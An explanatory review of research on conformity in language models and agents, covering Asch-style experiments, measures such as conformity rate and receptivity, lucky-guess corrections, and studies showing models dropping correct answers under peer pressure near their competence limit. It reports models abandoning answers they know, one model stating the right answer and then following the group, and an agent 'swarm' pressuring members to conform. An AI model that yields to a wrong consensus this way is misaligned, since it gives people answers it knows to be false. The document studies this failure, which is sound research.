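# How social influence leads AI agents into error near the limit of their competence

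## What does it mean for an agent to be right alone and wrong in company?

Conformity is the tendency to shift an answer or judgment toward the one that most of the group has given. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1930s, and in the past few years researchers have looked for the same behaviour in language models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a question about which college of the University of Cambridge is the oldest. The model correctly answers Peterhouse when asked alone, but answers King's College when several other participants in a dialogue have already said so. In the simplest version, the other participants name the wrong answer without giving reasons.

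A model's wrong answer in company is little evidence of social influence if the model would also have been wrong alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the model answer each factual question alone first, and keep only the questions it gets right. Solo accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without seeing any other answers.

### How agents see one another's answers

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text that continues it. An agent is a language model inside a program that keeps giving it new text (instructions, search results, messages from other agents) and carries out what the model writes, for instance by running code. Another agent's conclusions reach the model only as text in the prompt, alongside the question.

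In some systems, every agent reads a shared transcript before adding to it. In a debate, the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again, often for several rounds. In a review step, one agent has to approve or correct another's draft. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, say that agents now read one another's work in coding frameworks, research teams and debate systems. They also cite an investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and showed strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms. That incident concerned conduct, whereas the experiments mostly use questions with a known answer, so an outsider can check who was right.

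A peer is another agent or participant whose answer the model sees before giving its own final one. In most experiments the peers are scripted, meaning the experimenter writes their answers into the prompt and no other model is running. Live peers are models that produce their own answers.

### Asch's lines

Scripted peers go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The one real subject sat near the end, so he heard that answer from almost everyone else before he spoke. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, so the mistake was easy to see.

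In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 35 of the 37 students who judged the lines alone made no mistakes, and the error rate for all 37 was 0.7 per cent. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority erred on 36.8 per cent of the critical rounds, in which the majority answered wrongly. These students varied widely, with 29 never yielding and more than a quarter going along with the majority on eight or more of the twelve critical rounds. When the majority answered correctly, the same 123 students made only three errors in 738 judgments, so the wrong consensus caused the errors, rather than sitting in a group or speaking in public.

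Asch also varied the size and unanimity of the group. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents made little difference (with fifteen, the rate was 31.2 per cent). One truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority. Soffer and colleagues quote a steeper drop from Asch's first report of 1951, from about 32 per cent to 5.5. Even a partner who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced errors to 9 per cent. But once a partner who had answered correctly for six rounds joined the majority, subjects yielded about as often as people who had never had a partner.

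In interviews afterwards, the subjects who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that the others were right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

### Two reasons to go along

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of social influence. Informational influence is the pull to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations, in practice by going along to fit in or avoid standing out. A person can yield to normative influence while privately disbelieving the answer, or to informational influence from an opponent whose approval they don't care about. Informational influence can also come from an object.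 Deutsch and Gerard give the example of someone who compares two lines in an optical illusion and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result.

Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task on 101 students to separate normative from informational influence, with three confederates and 24 critical judgments for each subject. Subjects who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, supposedly without being identifiable, made 5.92. Anonymity removes much of the social reason to agree, so most of the remaining influence looks informational. This comparison probably understates the normative influence, since many subjects had not understood that they were anonymous. Another group also sat behind partitions, but was told that the teams with the fewest errors would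 win theatre tickets. Its members made an average of 12.47 errors, more than half of the critical judgments. The prize was for accuracy but made them less accurate, apparently because it made them a team, and seven of the fifteen spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the others.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) extends the contrast to language models that can read images. The prompts told each model either that the other participants would see its answer or that nobody would, and most of the twelve models conformed more in the public version. Comparing outputs cannot show whether anything inside a model resembles a wish to fit in, so "normative", when applied to a model, describes behaviour that appears under certain conditions, without implying a motive.

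### Difficulty and confidence in people

Papers on language models often cite human research for the idea that people conform more when a task is hard and when they are unsure of themselves. The human studies tend to support this, but less clearly than the citations suggest.

Asch designed his task to be easy. He reports that resistance depended considerably on how wrong the majority was. He widened the gap between the lines, hoping to find a point where everyone would refuse to go along, but he never found one, and some subjects still yielded at a difference of seven inches. The trial-by-trial counts he published in 1956 allow a rough check of whether people yielded more when the majority was closer to being right. Subjects erred on about 28 per cent of judgments when the standard line was 3 inches long, 35 per cent when it was 5 inches and 48 per cent when it was 8 inches. The majority's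 wrong choices were also closest, in proportion to the line's length, for the 8-inch line, where they were 16 to 22 per cent off, against 25 to 42 per cent for the 3-inch line. This is suggestive at best, because the trials also differed in their order and people judging alone almost never erred on any of them.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the effect of uncertainty directly by keeping the lines in view in one series and removing them about three seconds before the first answer in the other. Out of twelve possible errors toward the majority's answer, subjects made 2.20 on average with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Some of it could be due to forgetting, since the only solo comparison they mention is Asch's control group, which was not a test of memory. But the difference shrank or vanished when subjects wrote down their own judgment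 before hearing the others, which forgetting alone would not obviously explain.

They also added a reservation that the later literature seldom repeats. If a task is visibly hard for everyone, a person has no particular reason to trust the others' judgment over their own. Difficulty should increase informational influence only where the others seem better placed to know, or where their agreement is stronger evidence than a single uncertain opinion. Deutsch and Gerard had no data on this point. Their reservation makes it harder to apply the idea to groups of agents that all run on the same model, since those agents are likely to find the same questions hard.

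*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) varied how much accuracy mattered to the subjects. On an easy version of an Asch-style task, incentives for accuracy made people conform less to confederates who gave wrong answers. On a harder version, the same incentives made them conform more. This is the pattern to expect from informational influence, and it is harder to explain as mere politeness. Someone who badly wants to be right will trust their own judgment when they can see the answer clearly, and otherwise rely on whoever seems to know it.

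The developmental evidence is weaker support. Zhu and colleagues cite Morgan's 2015 work for the finding that humans copy more on difficult trials. But Morgan, Laland and Harris, in *The Development of Adaptive Conformity in Young Children*, studied children making judgments of number, and one of the paper's highlights is that children are "poor at using task difficulty to decide when to copy others". The rule seems to fit adults better. *Conformity and Group Performance*, a study of group decisions, cites Morgan's research for the principle that people use social information more as a task gets harder. Overall, the human evidence makes it reasonable to expect a difficulty effect in language models, but gives little indication of its size.

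### Inside the limit, near it and beyond it

A model's competence limit is the level of difficulty at which its solo answers stop being reliably correct. In one of the tasks that Bellina and colleagues use, the model sees a reference square and two other coloured squares, and has to say which of the two matches the reference. If the wrong square is a very different colour, the question is far inside the limit. As the wrong colour gets closer to the reference, the question moves near the limit, where the model still answers correctly but might fail if the difference were slightly smaller. If the colours are closer still, the model's solo answers become unreliable or wrong, and the question is beyond the limit.

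The effect of peer influence depends on where a question falls relative to the model's limit of competence. A model that yields far inside the limit is like Asch's students, who hardly ever erred alone and gave up an answer they could plainly see. Near the limit, the model can also abandon a correct answer, but it has weaker grounds for keeping it. Beyond the limit, the model usually has no correct answer to abandon, so wrong peers only replace one error with another, and peers who happen to be right can improve the result. The same readiness to follow a group can therefore lower accuracy on questions near the limit and raise it on questions beyond it.

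Researchers use "limit" or "boundary" both for questions a model can answer alone and for questions it can't, which makes their results hard to compare. Bellina and colleagues use "competence boundary" in the first sense, because they kept only images on which the model, judging alone, gave the right answer with certainty. Other work uses similar words for questions that models already fail on their own. Zhu and colleagues fall somewhere between. They rank the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, by the model's accuracy and count the low-accuracy subjects as hard, but they test only questions the model got right. In a hard subject, some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, since random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so some of the tested questions are in fact beyond the model's limit. The claim that models conform more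 at their limit can therefore be true in two papers that tested different kinds of question.

### Sycophancy and the wording of the prompt

Conformity to peers resembles sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people rate a model's answers during training and tend to like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Training doesn't obviously reward agreeing with peers, because they are neither the user nor the rater.

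Some evidence supports distinguishing conformity from an assistant's eagerness to please. Zhu and colleagues compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. All four conformed less afterwards. If conformity were just eagerness to please, tuning should have increased it. Soffer and colleagues told models that they were AI assistants and labelled their peers as either AI assistants or humans. The models adopted the wrong consensus 17.4 per cent of the time when it came from AI peers and 11.8 per cent when it came from humans, against 13.3 per cent with no labels. If they were simply deferring to people, they should have adopted the human consensus more often than the AI one.

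The two tendencies may share some causes, though an experimenter can still tell them apart by controlling who holds the opinion. Bellina and colleagues found that calling the peers "chatbots" instead of "participants" lowered conformity, and suggest that instruction tuning may have taught models to trust human input more. This may be compatible with the result from Soffer and colleagues, who also told the model that it belonged to the same group as its AI peers. In both studies, belonging to a group, even an arbitrary one, raised conformity. Soffer and colleagues also suggest that training in deference might explain why models did not discount human majorities as they discounted other outsiders.

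Rephrasing a question or reordering its options can change a model's answer, so a dialogue with other participants might cause errors through its format alone. Zhu and colleagues tested this with one of their models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They kept the dialogue and the number of participants but had each participant give a randomly chosen answer, so that there was no consensus to follow. Adding participants then made little difference to accuracy, whereas adding unanimous ones lowered it considerably, so the format alone does not explain the errors. The test does not show how far the model treats agreement as evidence and how far it merely copies a repeated string, because random answers remove both the agreement and the repetition. Wording also affects how much models conform. Phrases such as "I think it is Kings" produced more conformity than the bare word "Kings",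 although they carry no more information about which college is older.

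## How is susceptibility to peers measured, and what distorts the measurement?

Most experiments ask a model each question twice, once alone and once with peer answers in the prompt, and count how often its answer changes. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) applies a simple version of this protocol to 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

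1. The model answers every question alone.
2. The experimenter sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. For each question the model got right, the experimenter picks a wrong answer and writes it into the prompt as the unanimous answer of four other AI assistants, in short lines such as "I believe it is A." For each question it got wrong, the four assistants give the correct answer instead.
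4. The model answers again, with an option letter or a short phrase and nothing else.
5. The experimenter counts the changes in each group of questions.

Here, t is the correct answer, w is the wrong answer the peers give, a₀ is the model's solo answer, and a₁ is its answer after seeing the peers' answer. P(x | y) is the share of cases where y holds that also satisfy x.

- Conformity rate = P(a₁ = w | a₀ = t), with all peers answering w
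- Resistance = P(a₁ = t | a₀ = t), with all peers answering w
- Harmful revision rate = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t), which against wrong peers equals 1 − resistance
- Receptivity = P(a₁ = t | a₀ ≠ t), with all peers answering t

Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly on its own. When peers give wrong answers to those 100 questions, it keeps its answer on 70, switches to the peers' answer on 25 and gives a third answer on 5. Its conformity rate is 25 per cent, its resistance 70 per cent and its harmful revision rate 30 per cent. If correct peers then lead it to the right answer on 60 of the 100 questions it got wrong, its receptivity is 60 per cent.

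Studies that share these steps still differ in ways that affect the numbers. Hussain and Nielbo choose the wrong option by a fixed rule that spreads it evenly over the choices. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, use the wrong option that the model ranked highest when alone, which is probably the easiest one to move it towards. Hu and Qu also leave the model's first answer in the conversation, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's second prompt contains only the question and the peers' answers. Both studies use greedy decoding, so the model always gives its most probable answer. The same prompt should produce the same answer each time, so a change comes from the text the experimenter added.

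### Finer measures

A count of changed answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. If the probability of the wrong option rises from 5 to 45 per cent while that of the right one falls from 90 to 50, the model still answers correctly and the conformity rate stays the same.

Before a model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Hu and Qu read these probabilities at the point where the answer is due, keep only the option letters and rescale them to add up to one:

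p(o) = exp(ℓₒ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here ℓₒ is the logarithm of the probability of letter o, and the sum runs over all the options. The effect of the inserted answers is p₁(w) − p₀(w), the probability of the wrong option after they are inserted minus its probability before. When Hu and Qu's six models, which have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed from a correct answer to a wrong one, the probabilities usually shifted by a large amount. The models had given the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on average before the change, and they gave the wrong answer 0.92 afterwards. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it measures only an immediate answer, before any reasoning.

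An experimenter can also read the wrong option's probability again after adding each peer and plot it against the number of peers. The area under this curve, divided by the largest number of peers N, summarises how early and how far the model moved:

A = (1/N) Σₙ [pₙ₋₁(w) + pₙ(w)] / 2, for n from 1 to N

Two models might both have a zero probability of choosing the wrong option alone and a 0.8 probability with four peers, but one reaches 0.8 with the first peer and the other only with the fourth. The areas under their curves are 0.70 and 0.10. Areas are comparable only when studies use the same range of group sizes. A model that is already more likely to choose the wrong option alone also has a larger area, regardless of peer influence, unless the experimenter subtracts that solo probability.

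Where a company does not expose the probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it tended to use. It then chose among four words 100 times alone and 100 times after hearing from a group of each size (1, 2, 5 or 10 supposed participants). Everyone in the group named the same word, which was one the model chose less often alone. The conformity shift is the share of trials in which the model chose that word after the group answered, minus the share in which it chose it alone.

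Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also compare the full distributions of answers, for instance by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. This distance was almost always within 0.02 of the conformity shift, so nearly all the movement was to or from the word that the participants named. When the model also used that word on its own, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. When the word was far in meaning from the model's usual word, the shift was zero.

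These sentences have no single correct word, so a shift in the model's choice isn't a harmful revision. The measure also has a small upward bias, because it uses the same 100 solo trials to pick the less popular word and to set its baseline. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two words, the less frequent one in a sample of 100 would average about 46 per cent of choices, and would seem to gain four points in the next sample without any influence. This bias is too small to explain shifts of 22 to 49 points.

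### Correct answers that were guesses

The protocol counts each lucky guess as an answer that the model had and could lose. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its solo accuracy is then p = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Hussain and Nielbo's models averaged 36.9 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Assuming random guesses on the rest, the models could answer (0.369 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 15.9 per cent, of the questions without guessing. Lucky guesses account for the other 21.0 points of accuracy, or 57 per cent of the correct answers. On MMLU, where the models did much better, Hussain and Nielbo estimate that roughly 12 per cent of correct answers were guesses.

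This matters a great deal for claims about difficulty, because guesses make up more of the correct answers as accuracy falls. Against four wrong peers, the average conformity rate was 22.8 per cent on MMLU and 54.8 per cent on GPQA. If the models had given up 14.3 per cent of the answers they knew and 85.4 per cent of their lucky guesses on both tests, the different mixtures alone would produce both numbers:

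0.88 × 14.3 + 0.12 × 85.4 ≈ 22.8

0.43 × 14.3 + 0.57 × 85.4 ≈ 54.8

The harder test would then show more than twice the conformity, even though the models were no readier to give up something they knew.

A check by Hussain and Nielbo suggests that guessing does not fully explain why models give up correct answers. They kept only the correct answers that a model also held against a single wrong peer, reasoning that a model would probably drop a guess at the first contradiction. Faced with four wrong peers, models still gave up 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA, compared with 73.4 and 84.0 per cent of the answers that the filter removed.

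The filter selects answers by how well they withstand a peer, so it also removes known answers that the model gives up easily, which biases the remaining rate downward. It probably also lets many guesses through. After seeing one wrong peer, the model switched 36.5 per cent of its correct GPQA answers to the peer's option and fewer than 9 per cent to other options, so the filter removed at most about 45 per cent of the correct answers. If 57 per cent of the correct answers were guesses, at least a fifth of those that survived the filter are guesses. Guessing could therefore explain some of the remaining gap between the two tests.

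The formula is approximate because it assumes that a model either reliably answers a question correctly or guesses at random among the four options. A model that can rule out two of the options guesses right half the time, so it gets more lucky answers than the formula implies. A model with a firm misconception picks the same wrong option every time, so it gets fewer.

Researchers can also use option probabilities to screen out guesses. Hu and Qu looked at correct answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.99, and found that repeated wrong assertions still overturned 52 to 70 per cent of them. A high probability doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because small models can be overconfident, but it does rule out an even guess among four options. Guessing is hardly a problem in the study by Bellina and colleagues, who kept only images that the model judged with certainty.

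### Answers that would have changed anyway

Models also change their answers when nobody contradicts them. When Hu and Qu asked their models to double-check, 10.3 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. Six lines of neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7 per cent.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a control condition where six peers all said they were unsure. The models still changed 25.3 per cent of their answers, counting right and wrong ones together. The rate varied widely between models, with Qwen 2.5 changing 7.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 changing 44.0 per cent. Llama changed slightly fewer answers (39.4 per cent) when three peers gave right answers and three gave wrong ones. Without the control, an experimenter could easily mistake much of Llama's general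 instability for a response to its peers' answers.

Hussain and Nielbo had no such control, and rely instead on which answers the models switched to. Of the new answers, 83.6 per cent matched the peers' choice on MMLU and 89.4 per cent on GPQA. If the models were merely unstable, their new answers would be spread over the three wrong options, and only about a third would match by chance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options, 87.9 per cent reproduced the peers' wording exactly. This is good evidence that the inserted answers influenced the models, especially since the rule for picking the wrong option ignored each model's own preferences. The same check would be much weaker in Hu and Qu's design, where an unstable model would often switch to its second choice without peer influence.

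A more direct approach is to measure the drift. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) has agents revise percentage estimates and includes a control in which the model is asked to reconsider its estimate without seeing any peer's message.

To separate the effect of the peers from the effect of the repeated answer, Hu and Qu removed the speakers and inserted the line "The answer is X" six times, with a wrong option in place of X. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong under this and other conditions.

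| What the model saw before answering again | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six wrong lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines labelled "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people giving the wrong answer in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors giving the wrong answer | 79.4% |

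Hu and Qu conclude that only the increase above the speakerless rate should count as social, and ordinary peers produced essentially no increase. The same wrong answer had a similar effect inside a retrieved reference (80.4 per cent) and even inside a corrupted log file (67.7 per cent). This makes it less likely that the effect is sycophancy, with the model taking unattributed lines for the user's own opinion, because it is hard to see whose opinion those sources would express.

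In experiments that add peers one at a time, each new peer also repeats the wrong answer, so any added effect may come from the repetition rather than the speaker. With two of the models, Hu and Qu found that a single unattributed line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, while six differently named speakers overturned 62.7 per cent. The number of agreeing peers is therefore a poor measure of social pressure unless the experimenter also tests the same number of unattributed repetitions. The distinction between speaker and answer may matter little to someone running a group of agents, since every message from a peer contains both.

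### Models that know Asch's experiment

Asch's experiment is famous, and models' training text describes its procedure and results. A model could therefore go along with the group because it recognises the test and reproduces the expected outcome. An August 2026 preprint examined this with three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B. Five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer before the model responded. Some prompts told the model that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, and others presented the same task as routine. The task was either Asch's line comparison or a matching task with invented strings of symbols, which the model was less likely to have seen in training.

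When the prompt did not name the experiment, no model conformed on more than 0.9 per cent of trials. Naming it made no real difference to the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B then conformed on 83.3 per cent of the line trials and 39.2 per cent of the symbol trials. In some of these responses it gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group's consensus.

The preprint also tested adding a sentence that described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. When the prompt included both that sentence and the experiment's name, Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2 per cent of the line trials but only 3.8 per cent of the symbol trials, as expected if it were recalling the famous version. gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7 and 85.8 per cent respectively, so memory of the original task cannot explain most of its conformity. A sentence describing the model as sceptical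 and independent-minded eliminated conformity in all three models.

These results show that naming the experiment can produce conformity in at least one model, but not that models recognise the experiment when nobody names it. gpt-oss-120B may have treated the name as a hint about what to do. The near-zero conformity rates without the name are also weak evidence about questions near a model's limit, because the line task is very easy.

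Ordinary knowledge questions resemble Asch's lines less, but the prompt can still reveal that the model is being tested. Zhu and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model it is a participant in an experiment. Hussain and Nielbo tell the model only that four other AI assistants have answered the question, so it is harder to attribute their results to the model recognizing the test.

### Scripted peers and single templates

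Scripted peers let the experimenter control the model's input exactly, but they usually give no reasons for their answers. Hussain and Nielbo added the remark that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". Conformity on MMLU rose by 2.1 points on average, and it rose in only 14 of the 23 models. But the remark would fit almost any answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a real argument. Qu and colleagues suspect that the lack of reasons makes correct peers in particular less influential. A wrong answer without reasons may be enough to make a model less certain of its own, while a model that has failed to solve a question may need more than an answer letter to get it right.

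Scripted peers also give wrong answers whenever the experimenter wants them to, so they agree on a wrong answer as often for easy questions as for hard ones. A group of competent agents would seldom agree on a wrong answer to an easy one. The conformity rate measures what happens once a wrong consensus exists. The number of errors in practice also depends on how often a wrong consensus forms, and measuring that requires live peers.

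Hussain and Nielbo also used only one prompt template for each condition, so their rates may depend on its wording. Hu and Qu's experiments suggest that some changes of wording matter much more than others. Paraphrasing the unattributed lines barely changed the rate of harmful revision (65.9 per cent against 66.5), but switching from numbered people to named people with a conversational tone raised it by more than nine percentage points.

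Comparisons between tests often vary the format as well as the difficulty. Hussain and Nielbo report far more conformity on SimpleQA (71.0 per cent) than on MMLU. SimpleQA's questions are harder for these models, but they also test recall of isolated facts and require a short written answer, whereas MMLU gives lettered options that a model can check its answer against.

### What a claim about difficulty needs

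Guessing becomes more common among correct answers as questions get harder, and instability probably does too. Either could make conformity appear to rise with difficulty. A study should therefore report solo accuracy, the number of options and the rate of change without peers separately for each level of difficulty. The quantity to compare across levels is the excess

E(d) = P(a₁ = w | a₀ = t, wrong peers, d) − P(a₁ = w | a₀ = t, no peers, d)

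where d is the level of difficulty and w is the same wrong answer in both terms. The experimenter should compute it on answers that are unlikely to be guesses, with the same format at every level and preferably with several templates. If the claim is specifically about social influence, the study also needs Hu and Qu's speakerless condition at each level.

The number of usable answers also matters, and it falls quickly on hard tests. A model with 36.9 per cent accuracy on the 427 GPQA questions gets about 158 right, but knows only about 68 of those by the guessing formula. Models also differ so much that an average over 23 of them has a wide margin of error. Hussain and Nielbo's 95 per cent interval for conformity on GPQA runs from 44.3 to 65.3 per cent.

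A study should report the exact model and the date of each run, since companies can change a model without changing its name. In the experiments of *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), the rate at which agents gave to partners they had no information about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. The direction of the main effects was more stable than their size. Comparing easy and hard questions within a single run is therefore safer than comparing one study's rate for easy questions with another's for hard ones.

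## Can a group mislead a model that makes no mistakes alone?

Bellina and colleagues compared easy and hard questions within one experiment, using pictures whose difficulty they could set exactly. They kept only pictures that a model, judging alone, got right with probability 1. Scripted peers still led the models into error, in some cases almost every time, and more often on harder pictures. They also conclude, on much weaker evidence, that a model's confidence makes no consistent difference and that larger models stay vulnerable at the limit of their competence. Dolan, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), noted that the study was still a preprint without peer review in August 2026.

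### Three picture tasks

Each picture contains a reference and two options, A and B. The model picks the vertical line with the same length as the reference in the line task, the square with the same colour in the colour task, and the box with the same number of dots in the dot task. A program chooses the lengths, colours and numbers of dots at random and varies whether A or B is correct.

The twelve models are open-weight and read images as well as text. They are four Qwen models (3 to 32 billion parameters), three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion), four Ovis2 models (4 to 34 billion) and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion). Two of the smaller Qwen models could not reach perfect accuracy on lines or dots even at the easiest settings, so only the other ten models were tested on those tasks. Most of the detailed results come from the simplest task, colour, and from one model, Qwen2.5 32B.

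For the main experiments, Bellina and colleagues collected 100 pictures per model and task that the model solved with certainty, so its probability of error without peers was zero. They then added a list of replies from "the participants before you", each in one of ten neutral wordings, such as "I'm going with B" or "B seems right". The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. They measured conformity as the probability that the model chose the wrong letter after N wrong replies, using 64 random trials for each N.

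### Wrong peers and mixed groups

In most of the models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising with the number of wrong peers, with little sign of levelling off, and in some it came close to 1. A few of the larger models levelled off at around three or four peers, much as Asch's subjects did. The curves for Qwen2.5 32B were nearly the same on all three tasks, so in that model the effect does not depend on one kind of visual judgment. The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested also levelled off, with an average change of less than three percentage points between five and ten participants, although the sentences in that study had no single correct answer.

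When a question has only two options and the peers choose the wrong one, any error matches their answer. A model merely confused by the extra text would therefore look the same as one that followed the group. Hussain and Nielbo could tell these apart because their questions had more than one wrong option, and models that abandoned their answer usually switched to the one the peers had named.

Bellina and colleagues ran a different check, in which some of the replies were correct. When half were correct and half wrong, the effect on Qwen2.5 32B almost disappeared, although the prompt contained just as many replies. This means extra text alone doesn't explain the errors. But the result doesn't establish their further claim that the model was responding to "social disagreement" rather than to an artefact of the prompt, because a model that simply favoured whichever letter appeared more often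 would behave the same way. Unlike Hu and Qu, they did not test repeated answers without speakers.

Qwen2.5 32B also conformed markedly less when only 20 per cent of the replies were correct than when all were wrong. A truthful partner similarly reduced conformity among Asch's subjects, but Soffer and colleagues did not find this effect in general. In their text tasks, one correct reply among seven barely changed average conformity (14.1 per cent, against 13.3 per cent without it), and five of the twelve models conformed more.

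The two results may be compatible. All four of Soffer and colleagues' models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less when one peer was correct, though only by 0.6 to 3.5 points. They conformed only about 7 per cent of the time to begin with, so the rate could not have fallen far. A fifth of a group of ten is also two correct peers rather than one. The Qwen2.5 32B result should not be generalised to smaller models, which in Soffer and colleagues' experiments mostly kept the wrong answer until correct peers nearly outnumbered the others.

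Other work on images suggests that the basic effect is not limited to these twelve models or to two-letter answers. In *Trust the Eye or the Crowd?*, Luo, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5V on tasks ranging from simple perception to mathematics. The models often abandoned correct visual evidence in favor of a wrong opinion in the prompt.

In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on open-ended questions about 2,000 generated images. After subtracting changes that also happened without peers, they found that three unanimous scripted peers overturned more correct answers than the real answers of other models did. This held for all ten models, and the confidence intervals did not overlap for nine of them. Unanimity is probably only part of the reason, because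 real peers are sometimes right and so give a model less reason to abandon a correct answer.

### Audience, authority and shared identity

To test for normative influence, Bellina and colleagues wrote 100 matched pairs of statements, with one statement in each pair telling the model that its answer would be public and the other that it would be private. They then compared the areas under the two conformity curves. Making the answer public increased the area most in Gemma 3 27B, by nearly 20 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B, the model used for most of the detailed results, was one of the few with no sign of this effect. Its area decreased slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

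Other changes to the prompt follow the psychologist Bibb Latané's Social Impact Theory, which holds that influence on a person depends on the number of sources, their strength (for instance their authority) and their immediacy, or closeness to the person. Replacing "participants" with "scientists", "policemen" or "judges" increased conformity by about 15 per cent on average, while "kids" and "chatbots" reduced it. Status alone seems to have some effect, because judges and policemen have no obvious advantage at matching colours, though a scientist's answer might reasonably count as better evidence.

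In a real group of agents, the peers would be AI systems, so results obtained with the default label "participants" may overstate how much agents conform to one another.

To vary immediacy, the prompt gave the model a nationality, an ethnicity or a group named with a random letter, and attributed the replies to people from the same group or a different one. Models conformed more when the identity was shared, by more than 60 per cent in some models. In Soffer and colleagues' study, models conformed to their own group 16.7 per cent of the time and to another group 7.6 per cent, a gap of about nine points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is an area over several group sizes and the second is a rate with seven peers. Soffer and colleagues' models also conformed much less overall, which leaves less room for a group label to affect conformity.

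Distance in space or time also reduced conformity, by up to about 30 per cent, although a few smaller models showed no clear change. One comparison was between replies from participants who were "right here" and replies from participants up to ten metres away. Another was between replies given "right now" and replies from up to twenty minutes earlier. Neither detail has any bearing on whether a reply is correct, so the whole pattern is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Models may have learned the association from human writing, which is how Soffer and colleagues explain the effect of arbitrary group labels.

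### Ten levels of difficulty

In the colour task, a computer represents each colour by three numbers for its red, green and blue components. Bellina and colleagues define the simplicity of a picture as the distance between the reference colour and the wrong colour:

ΔRGB = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

For example, if the reference is (200, 60, 40) and the wrong square is (180, 70, 60), the distance is 30. If the wrong square is (100, 160, 140), the distance is about 173 and the picture is much easier. Difficulty is the largest simplicity value minus the picture's own. It depends only on the colours, so it is the same for every model, unlike a ranking of exam subjects by how often a model gets them right.

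For each model, Bellina and colleagues made 50 pictures at each of ten levels of difficulty, again keeping only those that the model solved with certainty. They measured the area under each conformity curve. In Qwen2.5 32B, conformity rose steadily with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the pictures by difficulty or by conformity gave the same order.

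This is strong evidence of a trend, but the 0.97 reflects only the order of the values, so conformity could rise by a lot or a little. It also comes from averages over sets of pictures, which hide the variation between individual pictures. The analysis must have used more and smaller sets than the ten levels, because the reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰, and even a perfect ordering of ten points would arise by chance about once in 3.6 million tries (or twice, counting the exact reverse).

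Lucky guesses distort this comparison less than they distort comparisons between easy and hard exams. The model is right with certainty at every level, so it can't be guessing evenly between A and B. The format and number of options also stay the same.

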